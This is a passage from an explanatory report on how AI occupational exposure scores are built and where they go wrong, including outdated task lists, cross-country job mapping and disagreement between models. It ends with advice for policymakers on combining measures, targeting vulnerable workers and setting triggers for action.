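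Lund and colleagues argue that research on who will be harmed, and when, still relies mostly on the 2023 numbers, while newer measures circulate mainly among specialists. They also count twelve quarterly updates to the O\*NET task list since 2023, which added some tasks, dropped others and changed the ratings of more.

Lund and colleagues also describe two studies that matched American occupations to another country's list. Humlum and Vestergaard used the scores to choose occupations for their Danish study of chatbots and could include only those with a clear Danish equivalent. Serôdio converted the scores to the UK classification and had to assume that jobs with matching titles involve the same work. If British paralegals do more of the work that American lawyers do, for example, their score is based on a different job.

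Errors in the scores probably vary in size between occupations. Lund and colleagues report that, when Yin and colleagues reran the rubric, the newer models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. The models agreed much more about purely physical or purely written work. An agency will therefore find the scores least reliable for the unclear cases it needs help with, such as site managers.

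### Advice for policymakers

Most current advice follows from these problems. Yin and colleagues recommend publishing results from several models, which applies to government reports as much as to research. Lund and colleagues call reliance on a single score "analytically fragile", even if that score is widely cited. They recommend that researchers date their scores and update them as AI improves, and that governments check scores based on another country's task list before using them.

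Combining different measures may help more than adding models to a single measure. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and co-authors, who found that no single exposure score predicts unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five accounted for 29.8 percent of the variation between occupations. Part of this improvement could come from fitting the weights to the data, so the combination would need to predict unemployment in later years before a ministry relied on it.

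Even an accurate ranking of occupations by exposure would be a poor basis for deciding who gets help. Manning and co-authors compared exposure with workers' ability to cope with losing a job, based on factors such as savings, age and transferable skills. They found that workers in highly exposed occupations tend to be better placed to adapt, so a retraining fund that started at the top of an exposure list would spend much of its money on people who need it least. They also found smaller groups with high exposure and few resources, and a government could look for those groups first.

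Lund and colleagues also want governments to involve workers, who know which parts of their jobs are missing from task lists, and to prepare for several outcomes instead of relying on one forecast. A government could decide in advance what would trigger a response. For example, it might extend unemployment benefits in an occupation once hiring there had fallen by a set amount for two quarters. It would use the exposure scores to choose which occupations to watch and employment data to decide when to act.

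Several proposals in the think-tank and Senate reports would make sense under almost any forecast, so the case for them does not depend on a total of 97 million or 1.5 million jobs. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff want companies to report when layoffs are due to automation. This would produce some of the data for which GPT-4.1's estimates had to substitute. The Tony Blair Institute recommends better job-matching and retraining services, and describes most of its proposals as "no-regrets" policies that should help in a range of scenarios.

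There is still a case for using the scores now, because employment data can only show an effect after it has begun. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan argue that governments should start preparing early because policies take a long time to work. People also have to choose courses and careers before the employment data is available, which is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its categories despite calling the effects of AI on employment "highly uncertain". Without a published ranking, a school leaver would have to rely on headlines or ask a chatbot, which would probably give one model's estimate without the caveats.
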